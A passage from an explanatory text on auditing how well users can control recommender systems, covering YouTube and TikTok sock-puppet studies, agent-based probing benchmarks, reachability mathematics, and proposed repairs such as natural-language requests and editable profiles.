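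In a separate survey of 2,757 people, 39.3% said their recommendations hadn't changed after they used YouTube's controls, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*. Another 27.6% said the unwanted videos had stopped, and 23% reported mixed results.

### Sock puppets on YouTube

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested the same four controls in August 2022 and got very different results. They used 140 sock puppet accounts, one of which failed. Each account watched 40 videos, for up to 30 minutes each, on one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism (criticism of religion by atheists), the American political left or the American political right. It then applied one strategy 40 times.

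Five accounts tried each strategy on each topic. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage and the top ten beside one particular video. They did this at the start, after the viewing, and after the 40 uses of the strategy. The viewing raised the topic's share of the homepage from between 2% and 11% to between 20% and 37%. The strategies then changed that share as follows, averaged over the four topics:

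| Strategy, applied 40 times | Change on the homepage | Change beside the video |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | −88% | −9% |
| Delete from watch history | −77% | −20% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | −49% | −2% |
| Dislike a video already watched | −45% | +24% |
| Watch politically neutral news | −38% | −1% |
| Dislike a recommended video | −30% | −17% |
| Only refresh the homepage | +32% | −2% |

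The 88% drop comes from a small sample. Each topic's share is based on about 50 videos, with ten recommended to each of five accounts. Across all four topics, on-topic videos fell from roughly 57 to 7 out of 200. The fall was still statistically significant for every topic, and for three of the four the final share was lower than the average before the accounts had watched anything.

None of the changes in the sidebar beside the video was significant. The accounts always collected these recommendations from the same on-topic video, and YouTube's sidebar seems to depend mostly on which video is playing. Liu and colleagues point to an earlier audit in which the sidebar did change. Its accounts collected recommendations first from a video promoting a conspiracy theory and later from one debunking it, so the playing video may have caused the change. The same effect might explain why the sidebar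 changed faster than the homepage when Hosseinmardi and colleagues' accounts switched from far-right to moderate videos. To measure a control's effect on the sidebar, an auditor has to keep the playing video the same.

### Why one button scored 11% and 88%

The choice of baseline explains almost none of the gap. Mozilla compared people who sent "Not interested" with a placebo group, while Liu and colleagues compared each account with itself. Comparing Liu and colleagues' "Not interested" accounts with those that only refreshed the homepage still gives an average reduction of 90%.

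Where the recommendations appeared matters more. Mozilla's extension recorded both the homepage and the sidebar, and Liu and colleagues found little effect in the sidebar. But even if half of the unwanted videos had appeared in each place, reductions of 88% on the homepage and 9% in the sidebar would average about 48%, still far above Mozilla's 11%.

The number of presses probably explains much of the rest. Volunteers who rejected any videos rejected an average of about five each, possibly on five different subjects, while each sock puppet could press the button up to 40 times on one topic. In the example, if "Not interested" counts as a rating of 0, the feed offers many items like A, the step size is 0.1 and the sharpness is 1, one press moves the user from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0). This cuts the chance of an item like A from 67.3% to 51.2%, a reduction of 24%. With the same recommender and button,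 forty presses move the user practically to (0, 0), where the chance is 25%, a reduction of 63%.

The accounts also differed in viewing history and activity. The sock puppets had a single, recent interest and did nothing during the test except press the button and refresh. The volunteers had ordinary viewing histories and kept using YouTube for weeks or months, during which they may have watched videos like the ones they had rejected.

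Both figures can therefore be correct. Liu and colleagues' 88% is closer to a best case, like maximum reachability, because it shows what a determined person could do to the homepage. Mozilla's 11% is closer to an average outcome, since it includes people who use the button sparingly or inconsistently. The 11% is more useful to someone deciding whether to click the button once, and the 88% to a regulator asking whether the system can respond at all.

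The two audits probably reached different conclusions about the best button because they defined unwanted content differently. Mozilla looked for videos similar to one rejected video, and many of those may come from the same channel, so blocking the channel removes them. Liu and colleagues looked for a whole topic, which many channels cover. After their accounts used "Don't recommend channel", at most 2% of the homepage came from blocked channels, but 16% to 24% came from other channels on the same topic.

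YouTube's reply to Mozilla also concerned this definition. In a statement quoted by 9to5Google, the company wrote that "our controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", since doing so could create echo chambers, and that the report ignored how its systems work. The reply is a partly fair objection to Mozilla's measure, because a person who rejects one video about vaccines may not want to lose them all. But it fits poorly with the sock puppet results from 2022, in which repeated presses of "Not interested" removed most of a topic from the homepage, including videos from channels the accounts had never rejected. The button came close to filtering out topics, even if YouTube did not design it to. Neither audit shows how the buttons work now.

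### Whether people know about the controls

A control that works in an audit is no use to someone who doesn't know it exists. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults who use YouTube, excluded 26 who failed attention checks, and weighted the rest to match the age and gender of American users.

| Control | Knew about it | Had used it against unwanted videos | Rated effectiveness, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
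| Dislike | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |
| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
| Delete from watch history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |

The figures for use cover only people who knew about the control and had received unwanted recommendations, and only people who had used it rated its effectiveness. The 44% who had never heard of "Not interested" are therefore not counted as people who chose not to use it. Multiplying the awareness rate by the usage rate suggests that slightly under half of people with unwanted recommendations had tried "Not interested", the button that worked best in the sock puppet test.

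Users rated "Don't recommend channel" above "Not interested", which matches Mozilla's ranking but not the sock puppets'. This may be because people notice more easily when a channel disappears than when a topic becomes less common.

People use a control more when it is easy to see. To measure this, Mozilla included a group without the "Stop Recommending" button, and Liu and colleagues report that people who had the prominent button were more than twice as likely to give feedback. An auditor should therefore report both what a control does and how many steps it takes to find. On TikTok, for example, "Not interested" appears only when someone opens the share menu or presses and holds a video.

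### Matched copies on TikTok

TikTok's main feed, the For You page, shows one video at a time and adapts quickly to what people watch or skip. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can remove a topic from the feed. They used cooking, fitness and sports betting as topics, and ran the tests on the mobile app rather than the website.

To build an interest, an account searched for the topic and watched the first 25 results. It then went through 200 videos on the For You page, watching everything on the topic and skipping the rest after two seconds at most. The topic made up 44.5% of the 200 videos for cooking and for sports betting, and 38% for fitness. For a comparison account that skipped everything, 8.5% of the videos were about cooking and 1.5% were about each of the other two topics.

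The researchers then copied the account by creating new accounts with the same For You viewing history. In most sock puppet audits, two accounts that follow the same script soon see different videos, because the feed is partly random, and so build up different histories. Copies start the next stage with the same history, so later differences come from the treatment or from chance.

To check that copying an account transferred its interests, Kaplan and colleagues compared the next 200 videos shown to each of eight accounts, before any account reacted to them. One account was interested in cooking, four were copies of it and three were new. The copies were shown about as many cooking videos as the original and far more than the new accounts. A sample of 200 videos per account was too small to reliably detect differences of several percentage points, but large enough to reveal a failure to transfer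 the interest.

In a preliminary test with cooking, pairs of copies followed three rules for 200 videos each:

| What the copies did with cooking videos | Cooking videos out of 400 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 122 | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 64 | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not interested" | 19 | 4.75% |

The share for accounts that used "Not interested" was 84% lower than for accounts that kept watching, and not significantly different from the share for accounts with no interest in cooking. But someone who dislikes a video would probably skip it anyway, so the button's 70% reduction compared with skipping is a better measure of what it adds. The true benefit may be larger, because these accounts watched each video before rejecting it, and watching is a sign of interest.

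The main experiment compared skipping with the button in 15 runs, five for each topic. Both methods reduced the topic over time. The button did significantly better than skipping in three of the five cooking runs, three of the fitness runs and four of the sports betting runs. In the other five runs, skipping worked about as well. A single run, even with hundreds of videos, could therefore have suggested either that the button works better or that the two methods work about equally well.

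Each reaction in a feed affects which videos come next, so the videos aren't independent. Kaplan and colleagues' significance tests treat them as independent, which probably makes differences within a run look more certain than they are. The number of runs that show the same difference is more reliable evidence.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, classified videos as on or off topic using their descriptions, hashtags and creators' profiles. Its labels matched human labels about 94% to 96% of the time, but it missed roughly a fifth of cooking videos. These misses lower all the cooking figures but shouldn't much affect the comparison between groups, unless one group saw more of the kind of video it missed.

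### Relapse

In the last stage, Kaplan and colleagues had one account in each pair resume watching the topic while the other kept skipping it or pressing "Not interested". They counted a relapse if the account that resumed watching received significantly more videos on the topic than the other did over the next 200 videos.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
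| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

The button seems to have prevented relapses better than skipping did, with 5 relapses in 15 runs compared with 11 for skipping. The differences between topics are less certain, because five runs each are too few to rule out chance.

The test is also hard to interpret for sports betting, because an account can go back to watching a topic only if its feed still offers some of it. New accounts saw about three betting videos in 200, so an account whose interest TikTok had fully removed would have had almost no betting videos to watch. The lack of a relapse could mean that TikTok was still applying the earlier feedback, or just that the account had little chance to show a renewed interest.

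Whether relapse is a fault depends on what people mean by "Not interested". If someone watches cooking videos again, a feed that shows more of them is responding to the user, as control requires. But a person trying to stop gambling may want a rejection to last even if they give in and watch a betting video. To separate these cases, an auditor needs a third group that stops pressing the button but keeps skipping the topic. If the topic returns there too, the platform has restored it without any new sign of interest.

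The example shows that a single rating can cancel the effect of many earlier ones. After 40 ratings of 0 for items like A, the user's factor is practically (0, 0). If the user then lapses and rates another such item 5, the factor moves by 0.1 × 5 × (2, 0), back to (1, 0), where it started.

Least squares, unlike the gradient step, still counts the old ratings. If the newcomer from the earlier example, with one rating of 2 for an item at (1, 0) and λ = 1, gives the same 40 zeros and then a 5, the 5 raises the chance of an item like A only from about 25% to 28%. Testing for relapse can therefore give an outsider a clue about the update rule, although a platform could produce the same pattern in other ways, such as blocking a topic for a fixed period.

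### Letting software choose the actions

The YouTube and TikTok audits tested a few scripts that the researchers wrote in advance. In automated probing, software selects each action based on what the recommender has just shown, so it can search many more sequences of actions.

*AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for auditing feeds like TikTok's from outside. The auditor chooses a topic and, optionally, a mood. A program scores how closely each video matches that choice and uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, to learn which actions bring up closer matches. This takes thousands of videos, and 1,000 videos at 30 seconds each take more than eight hours. TikTok's bot detection also sometimes interrupted the program's accounts.

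The live test therefore used a simpler fixed rule. The program liked a video if a classifier labeled it a match and otherwise skipped it. After at least 100 videos, once 4 of the last 10 had matched, the program scrolled through another 50 without liking any. Le and colleagues ran eight experiments, including one control in which the program only scrolled.

After about 100 videos, the account looking for pets had received three times as many matching videos as the control, and the one looking for sports twice as many. Both feeds kept supplying matching videos at a similar rate after the accounts stopped liking them. An account that looked for sad videos on any subject received no more of them than the control, but sad videos about mental health reached two to three times the control's level. The researchers suggest that TikTok personalises by topic more than by mood. Because each experiment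 used only one account, the results show that steering is possible but give little evidence of how much it varies.

CtrlBench-Rec, the test system that Zhou and colleagues built, goes further by using a group of language-model agents as simulated users. The researchers tested it on copies of recommenders that they ran themselves, not on live platforms, but the agents saw only the recommendations. It has three tasks:

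- Target discovery counts how many items from chosen categories the agents can find.
- Interest shaping measures how closely an agent's activity comes to match a chosen mix of interests.
- Popularity bias mitigation tests whether agents can get the recommender to show obscure items instead of popular ones.

The agents start as 100 simulated users with different tastes. After the agents complete two rounds with the recommender, the program groups similar ones, has them discuss what they found, and merges them into about half as many. It does this twice and ends up with roughly 26 agents, which the paper calls super probes.

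Besides NARM and BGE, Zhou and colleagues tested the probes on SASRec, which learns from sequences of past choices like NARM, on TwHIN-BERT, which turns text into factors like BGE, and on a system that uses the language model Qwen3.5-4B to write search terms based on a user's history. The table shows the share of target films that each group found in 20 rounds:

| Recommender | 26 random agents | 26 trained probes | 100 random agents |
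|---|---|---|---|
| NARM | 2.9% | 3.7% | 7.5% |
| SASRec | 6.6% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| TwHIN-BERT | 7.2% | 12.1% | 12.6% |
| BGE | 23.4% | 27.4% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 10.1% | 13.9% | 20.1% |

The 26 trained probes beat 26 random agents on every recommender but lost to 100 random agents every time. Elsewhere the paper states that the probes outperform the 100 agents, and a summary table lists 12.07% for the probes and 6.63% for the random agents. The 12.07% matches the probes' result on TwHIN-BERT, but the detailed table lists 12.60% for the random agents on that recommender, so the two tables seem to contradict each other.

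Neither comparison is fair, because the groups made different numbers of visits to the recommender. A hundred agents acting for 20 rounds make 2,000 visits, while 26 make 520. The probes also needed about 300 visits during training, for a total of about 820, as many as 41 random agents would make. By linear interpolation between the two random groups, 41 random agents would roughly match the probes on NARM and BGE and do worse on the other three. This rough estimate suggests that training helped less than the comparison between equal numbers of agents implies. Auditors who compare search methods should give each the same number of visits, including those used for training.

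The probes found few rare films. Of the 44 film noirs in the MovieLens data, they found three (6.8%). Romances were much more common, but the probes found only 6.4% of the 471, compared with 19.6% of war films. Zhou and colleagues think romances are too varied to have a clear centre that an agent can steer towards. In the task on popularity bias, the probes found rare films faster than random agents at first, but after 40 rounds every method had found few of them.

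In a 200-round test by Zhou and colleagues, agents found at most about 55% of the targets, and the paper concludes that the recommender can't reliably connect users with the rest. A better search might have found more, so the test doesn't establish this. It shows that at least 55% of the targets could each be reached by some agent. Because the figure pools the discoveries of many agents with different histories, it is closer to a lower limit on availability than to a measure of any one user's recourse.

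The results for interest shaping need similar care because the similarity formula uses the items an agent has interacted with. Part of any improvement therefore reflects the agent's own choices rather than a change in what the recommender offered. An auditor of user control should instead measure all the recommended items, including those the agent ignored.

### Finding causes and proving limits

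An outside test can show that a button has an effect, but it rarely shows which component caused it. Suppose an outsider tests the example under top-1, with a step size of 0.1 and one rating of E. Every account sees A, whatever rating it gives. The update rule stops B from being shown and the scorer stops C, but the outsider can't tell the two failures apart.

Sometimes the pattern of results narrows down the possible explanations. In Liu and colleagues' audit, "Don't recommend channel" removed the blocked channels almost completely but left other channels on the topic in place, as a simple filter would. "Not interested" also reduced videos from channels that the accounts hadn't rejected, which suggests that it changed the scores of similar videos. But a separate rule that blocks related channels could have the same effect, and only someone with access to the system could tell which it was.

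It is even harder to prove from outside that something is impossible, because a failed search covers only the actions the auditor tried. Even for those actions, a topic that doesn't appear in 200 recommendations could still have up to a 1.5% chance of appearing in each one, at 95% confidence.

The auditor can still test a specific promise. If a platform tells users that pressing "Not interested" will reduce similar videos, a well-run experiment that finds no reduction is evidence against that claim, even if some other action would have worked. The auditor should also report how large an effect the test could have missed.

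## Repairing a recommender that fails, and testing it again

The right repair depends on which part of the recommender caused the failure. If it was the selection policy, changing a setting such as the sharpness may be enough. If no user factor can rank an item first, the recommender needs a different scorer. If users' ratings barely move their factors, it needs a different update rule, or the users need better items to rate. A repair can give users control over one item and take away their control over another, so the auditor has to test the recommender again.

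### Adding a dimension to the scorer

Curmei and colleagues proved that an engineer can make every item a corner of the convex hull without changing any prediction. The engineer adds one number to every factor. If L is the length of the longest item factor, the new factors are

new q = (q, √(L² − ‖q‖²)) and new p = (p, 0)

The zero in the user's factor multiplies the new number in the dot product, so all scores stay the same. Every item factor now has length L, so every distinct item is a corner, as in systems that scale all factors to length 1.

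In the example, L is 2 and C's factor becomes (0.8, 0.8, 1.65). C's squared length is now 4 and its largest dot product with another target item is still 1.6, so C passes the fast test. Curmei and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between accuracy and reachability is not inevitable.

The repair also changes what a rating does. E's factor becomes (0, 1, 1.73). With a step size of 0.5, rating E as r moves the user from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0.5r, 0.87r):

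| Target item | New factor | Score after rating E, old model | Score after rating E, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| B | (0, 2, 0) | r | r |
| C | (0.8, 0.8, 1.65) | 0.8 + 0.4r | 0.8 + 1.83r |
| D | (−1, −1, 1.41) | −1 − 0.5r | −1 + 0.72r |

Any rating above 0.66 now puts C first. But C outscores B at every permitted rating, so the user can no longer reach B. Under softmax with β = 1, C's best chance rises from 25.2% to 99.2%, while B's falls from 86.1% to 11.2%. The two models make identical predictions before the user acts, but they give the user control over different items.

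The sign of the new number also affects what the user can reach. The proof determines only the number's square, so the engineer could give E −1.73 instead. The user could then reach B but no longer C.

Curmei and colleagues' guarantee that the user can reach every item applies only when rating values are unbounded and the user can rate at least d + 1 items whose extended factors are linearly independent. The example requires three such items. Their own MovieLens model had 64 dimensions, so a user would need 65, but their audit let users rate at most 20.

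The predictions may not stay the same for long either. The newcomer from the least-squares example gave a 2 to one item at (1, 0). If the system recomputes this person's factor using the extended item factors, it gets (0.4, 0, 0.69). C then scores 1.46 and A scores 0.8, so the newcomer's top recommendation changes without any new rating. E's factor is also now twice as long, so after a rating of 5, the gradient step raises the predicted rating for E to 10, on a scale that ends at 5. The engineer would have to reduce the step size.

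The scorer test can't detect any of this, because every model repaired in this way scores 100%. The auditor should instead repeat the test of the update rule, using only the actions that the interface allows.

Engineers could also build reachability into training. Dean and colleagues suggest requiring each item's squared length to be at least as large as its Nth-largest dot product with another item, which is nearly the condition in their fast test. This requirement isn't convex, so they propose a relaxed version but leave it for future work. Training this way could change the predictions, unlike adding a dimension, so engineers would also have to measure accuracy again.

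### Choosing better items to rate

If the update rule limits users, the platform can offer them more items to rate, offer more varied ones, and let them correct old ratings. Curmei and colleagues suggest a sidebar that invites people to re-rate items from their history. This would suit neighbourhood models, in which editing past ratings gave users the most influence.

New users are a good place to start, because the platform often chooses the first items they react to, usually to learn their tastes quickly. *Combating the Cold Start User Problem in Model Based Collaborative Filtering* (2017), for example, treats these items as interview questions. Dean and colleagues propose judging an onboarding set also by how much recourse it gives users.

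Suppose the platform picks two items for each newcomer in the example to rate, and the system computes the newcomer's factors by least squares with λ = 1. If the items have factors (1, 0) and (0, 1), a newcomer gets A by rating the first item higher and B by rating the second higher. If the factors are (0, 1) and (0.1, 1), top-1 shows B whatever ratings the newcomer gives, unless both ratings are 0. Newcomers who rate the second pair start with less control because of the items the platform picked.

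To compare the effort that different sets require, Dean and colleagues calculate how many rating points it takes to move a user one unit in the hardest direction:

‖M†‖ = max over σ of (σ² + λ) / σ

Each σ is a singular value of the table of item factors and measures how strongly the set covers one direction. The result is 2 for the varied pair and 14.2 for the similar pair. A user cannot reach 14.2 with two ratings between 0 and 5.

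The formula leaves out directions that the set doesn't cover. Two identical items at (0, 1) get 2.1, almost as good as the varied pair, though they allow movement in only one direction. An auditor should therefore count the independent directions before comparing effort. Finding the best possible set is computationally hard, so Dean and colleagues recommend using these measures to choose between sets that a platform is already considering.

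Onboarding also has to be short. According to *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024), asking new YouTube Music users about individual items would be precise but couldn't cover enough of the catalogue in the time available. The service has them pick artists from a scrolling list instead. An audit of such a screen should treat each choice of artist as an action and test what new listeners can reach with a realistic number of choices.

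### Requests in ordinary language

Ratings are an indirect way to ask for something. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, describe a method that lets people type what they want, such as "movies with inclement weather", and adds the request to the ranking:

score = usual score + w × fit between the item and the request

The weight w sets how much the request counts. Asking a large language model to judge every item for every request would be too slow, so Carroll and colleagues had a language model judge examples in advance and trained two smaller models to imitate its judgments. One turns the user and the request into a list of numbers, the other does the same for each item, and the fit is the dot product of the two lists. The system can compute the item lists beforehand, so a new request needs only one run of the first model. This is fast enough to use for choosing the shortlist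 as well as ordering it.

A request can let a user reach an item that they could not reach with any rating. Suppose the example user asks for something that fits C at 0.9 and A at 0 (invented figures). If the request has a weight of 2, C scores 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.6 and beats A, but with a weight of 1, C scores 1.7 and A stays first. An auditor therefore needs to know the weight, which may matter as much as the quality of the language model.

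The training data came from MovieLens and consisted of 220,000 simulated judgments. To test the method, Carroll and colleagues picked pairs of MovieLens users and tried to make one user's top ten resemble the other's. They began with the best combination of genre and decade filters they could find. Then a language model that could see both lists wrote requests, with up to three attempts from each starting point. The requests closed 30% of the remaining distance for pairs that started close together and up to about 45% for more distant pairs.

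This is close to a best case, like maximum reachability, because the program had the list of target films, made several attempts and kept the best result. A fairer comparison would give the filters the same number of attempts and include requests written by people who can't see the list.

In a separate study, 19 users of the film site Letterboxd spent eight minutes with the filters alone and eight minutes with the filters and CTRL-Rec:

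| Measure | Filters only | Filters and CTRL-Rec |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of control, 1 to 7 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Ease of expressing preferences, 1 to 7 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Satisfaction, 1 to 7 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort, 1 to 7 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Recommended films already watched | 15% | 5% |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |

The differences in effort and in films marked "Interested" weren't significant. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't reduce engagement, but a short session with 19 people is too small a test to rule out a moderate drop. The weight of 0.995 suggests that viewing history hardly affected the order. The study therefore provides little evidence of how well the method balances requests against past behaviour, which is one of its main claimed advantages.

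The scorer test still works if the system adds the two scores as in the formula. The auditor joins each item's usual factor to its list for requests and tests the longer factor. In their experiments, however, Carroll and colleagues got better results by ranking the films on each score separately and combining the ranks. The test doesn't cover that version, so the auditor would have to try many requests instead.

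### A profile the user can rewrite

CTRL-Rec leaves the platform's model of the user alone and adds a request to it. Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, replace that model with a written profile. Their system, CCBR, works in four steps:

1. An AI model describes each item from its content, such as a film trailer, a product photo or an audio clip.
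2. A language model summarises the descriptions of a user's past items in a short profile, which the user can read and edit.
3. A text encoder turns the profile into a list of numbers. Training brings this list close to the factor that an ordinary recommender learned from the same person's behaviour.
4. A copy of that recommender's scoring stage, adjusted to work with the profile, uses the list to score the catalogue.

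Editing the profile moves the user's factor directly, so it would help the veteran in the example, whose nine old zeros made new ratings nearly useless. But it wouldn't help anyone get C if the scoring stage ends in a dot product, because the hull argument still applies to the item factors, whatever the profile says. CCBR can therefore repair the update rule, while CTRL-Rec can also get around a limit in the scorer.

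Using only the written profile makes recommendations less accurate. Öncel and colleagues tested CCBR with seven recommenders on three datasets and measured accuracy with NDCG, which gives more credit for placing the right items near the top. It fell in all 21 comparisons:

| Dataset | Fall in NDCG across the seven recommenders |
|---|---|
| Films (MovieLens 20M) | 2.6–6.3% |
| Clothes (H&M) | 2.9–17.8% |
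| Music (Million Song Dataset) | 9.1–32.2% |

They describe the results as competitive, which is fair for films but harder to accept for music. Curmei and colleagues' construction shows that control doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but a short text leaves out details that a long history contains.

To test control, Öncel and colleagues had a language model add one trait at a time to the profile, such as a film genre, or remove one, and counted how many of the top 20 items had that trait before and after. Removing a genre clearly reduced its share. Adding one worked well for some genres and less well for others. Drama was particularly hard to add or remove, probably because half the films in the catalogue have that label.

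When the language model changed "the user enjoys horror" to "the user dislikes horror", the system consistently ranked horror films lower only if it had been trained on profiles that included dislikes. Without that training, users who want to avoid horror are safer deleting every mention of it than writing that they hate it, though few would guess this.

Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026), in *SteerEval*, found a more serious version of this problem. They added a sentence to written profiles asking for more or less of a genre, or of something that people may want a warning about, such as a dog dying. They measured the chance that a film with that trait ranked above a film without it. When a language model scored each film, this chance rose by 4.8 percentage points after requests for more and fell by 2.7 points after requests for less. With a ranker that compared lists of numbers computed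 from the texts, the chance rose by 6.4 points after requests for more, but it also rose by 4.7 points after requests for less. Mentioning a dog probably made the profile more similar to descriptions of films with dogs in them.

The experiment used small, general-purpose models with no extra training, so better models may handle "not" correctly. Still, an auditor of any written control should test requests for less as well as requests for more. Refusals also matter, because a control could reject the name of a disturbing subject that a person is trying to avoid. The researchers tested only 75 of their 128 content warnings, excluding those that language models tended to misread or reject, probably because of safety rules.

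For CCBR, the auditor can treat edits to the profile as the action set and apply the tests of maximum reachability and lift. People should write some of the edits, because a language model may phrase them in ways that suit the system better than people do. The auditor should also check whether an edit lasts, because a platform that writes a new summary after every few items watched may put back what the user took out. Creating a summary took 10 to 13 seconds in Öncel and colleagues' test, so a platform has a reason to limit how often it creates one.

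### An agent that searches for the user

CTRL-Rec and CCBR need the platform's cooperation. *AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026) presents a method that people can use without it. A language-model agent starts from the list of related items on the page the user is viewing. It opens the page of a promising item, adds that page's related items to its pool, and repeats this up to a set number of times. It then picks the items that best fit the user's instructions.

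Sato simulated a platform by training a recommender on public data about films, music and shopping, and linking each item to those with the most similar factors. The test covered 100 users per dataset. The agent could open eight pages and had to return ten items:

| Goal | Platform's own list | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Five films from before 1990 and five later ones | 0% of users | 68% of users |
| Different film genres | 5.5 | 8.9 |
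| Different music genres | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Five products below the median price and five above | 16% of users | 64% of users |

An earlier agent that only reordered the platform's list did no better than the list itself, because it had no new items to choose from. Opening just one extra page produced a large improvement.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the agent's choice of pages, because opening eight pages also lets the agent choose from up to 90 items instead of 10. A comparison with an agent that opens eight random pages and makes its final selection in the same way would separate the effect of choosing pages well from the effect of having a larger pool.

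In the example, the agent could find C but never D, because the related-item lists link to C and not to D. The right test is therefore the one for related-item lists, with a limit on the number of pages.

An agent of this kind doesn't repair the recommender, so people who don't install it get the same feed as before. An auditor should therefore report results with and without the agent. The agent also slows browsing and adds traffic to the site. Sato suggests reusing lists that the browser saved during ordinary visits, though these cover only pages the person has already opened.

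### Effort, privacy and manipulation

A repair that demands too much effort will help only a few enthusiasts. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 19 people a clickable mock-up based on TikTok. Its settings controlled how much each kind of personal data counted, how far back the system looked and how many random posts it mixed in. Participants liked these ideas but worried about complexity, and seven preferred ready-made modes to building their own.

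Participants gave the mock-up an average rating of 4.51 out of 5 for control, compared with 2.77 for the recommenders they normally used. But the researchers built the mock-up in Figma, a design program, so the sliders weren't connected to a working recommender. Some participants said that simply having controls made them trust the platform more, even if they never used the controls or weren't sure they worked. A company could therefore get much better survey results without repairing its recommender, so a survey can't replace a second audit.

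The slider for random posts is nonetheless a promising repair, because it lets users adjust the selection policy. In the example, no single sharpness suits both someone who wants B and someone who wants C, but a slider would let each choose. The auditor would then add the slider's positions to the action set.

Written controls can also reveal a lot about a person. A platform learns more from a request to stop showing gambling videos than from a skipped video. In the position paper *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) warn that an assistant that follows someone across several services could infer things the person never disclosed. They argue that people need to be able to withdraw access to a profile after sharing it. In Wu and colleagues' study, five people felt uncomfortable when they saw a log of how their actions had shaped their feed, though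 others preferred knowing.

Sellers and platforms can also use language to influence recommendations. A seller could fill a product's name or description with words that people often use in requests. To test for this, an auditor can change the text without changing the product and see whether the product's rank moves. Platforms can use language to change a recommender's goals, often with little or no retraining, as *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Someone could edit a system's instructions after it passes an audit and change how it works, so the auditor should record which version of the instructions was in use.

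An advantage of requests and profile edits over ratings is that they don't reduce stability as long as the item factors stay fixed, because they then change only the recommendations of the person who wrote them.

### Running the second audit

The second audit should use the same pass mark and effort limit as the first, and test both the original target items and a new random sample. Engineers who know which items failed may fix only those, so the new sample is needed to show whether the repair helps more widely. Retesting the original items shows whether any that used to pass now fail, as B did.

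A new control needs its own effort limit. Typing three requests takes longer than tapping three buttons, so it makes sense to compare controls by time as well as by number of actions. The auditor should also try several wordings of each request, because a control that works with only one phrasing will fail most people.

An auditor who can only observe recommendations can use simulated users to compare the old and new systems. Zhou and colleagues, who built the CtrlBench-Rec test, found that a starting history of four to six actions gave the best balance of results and cost. But a repair for people with long histories, like the veteran, also needs testing on long histories.
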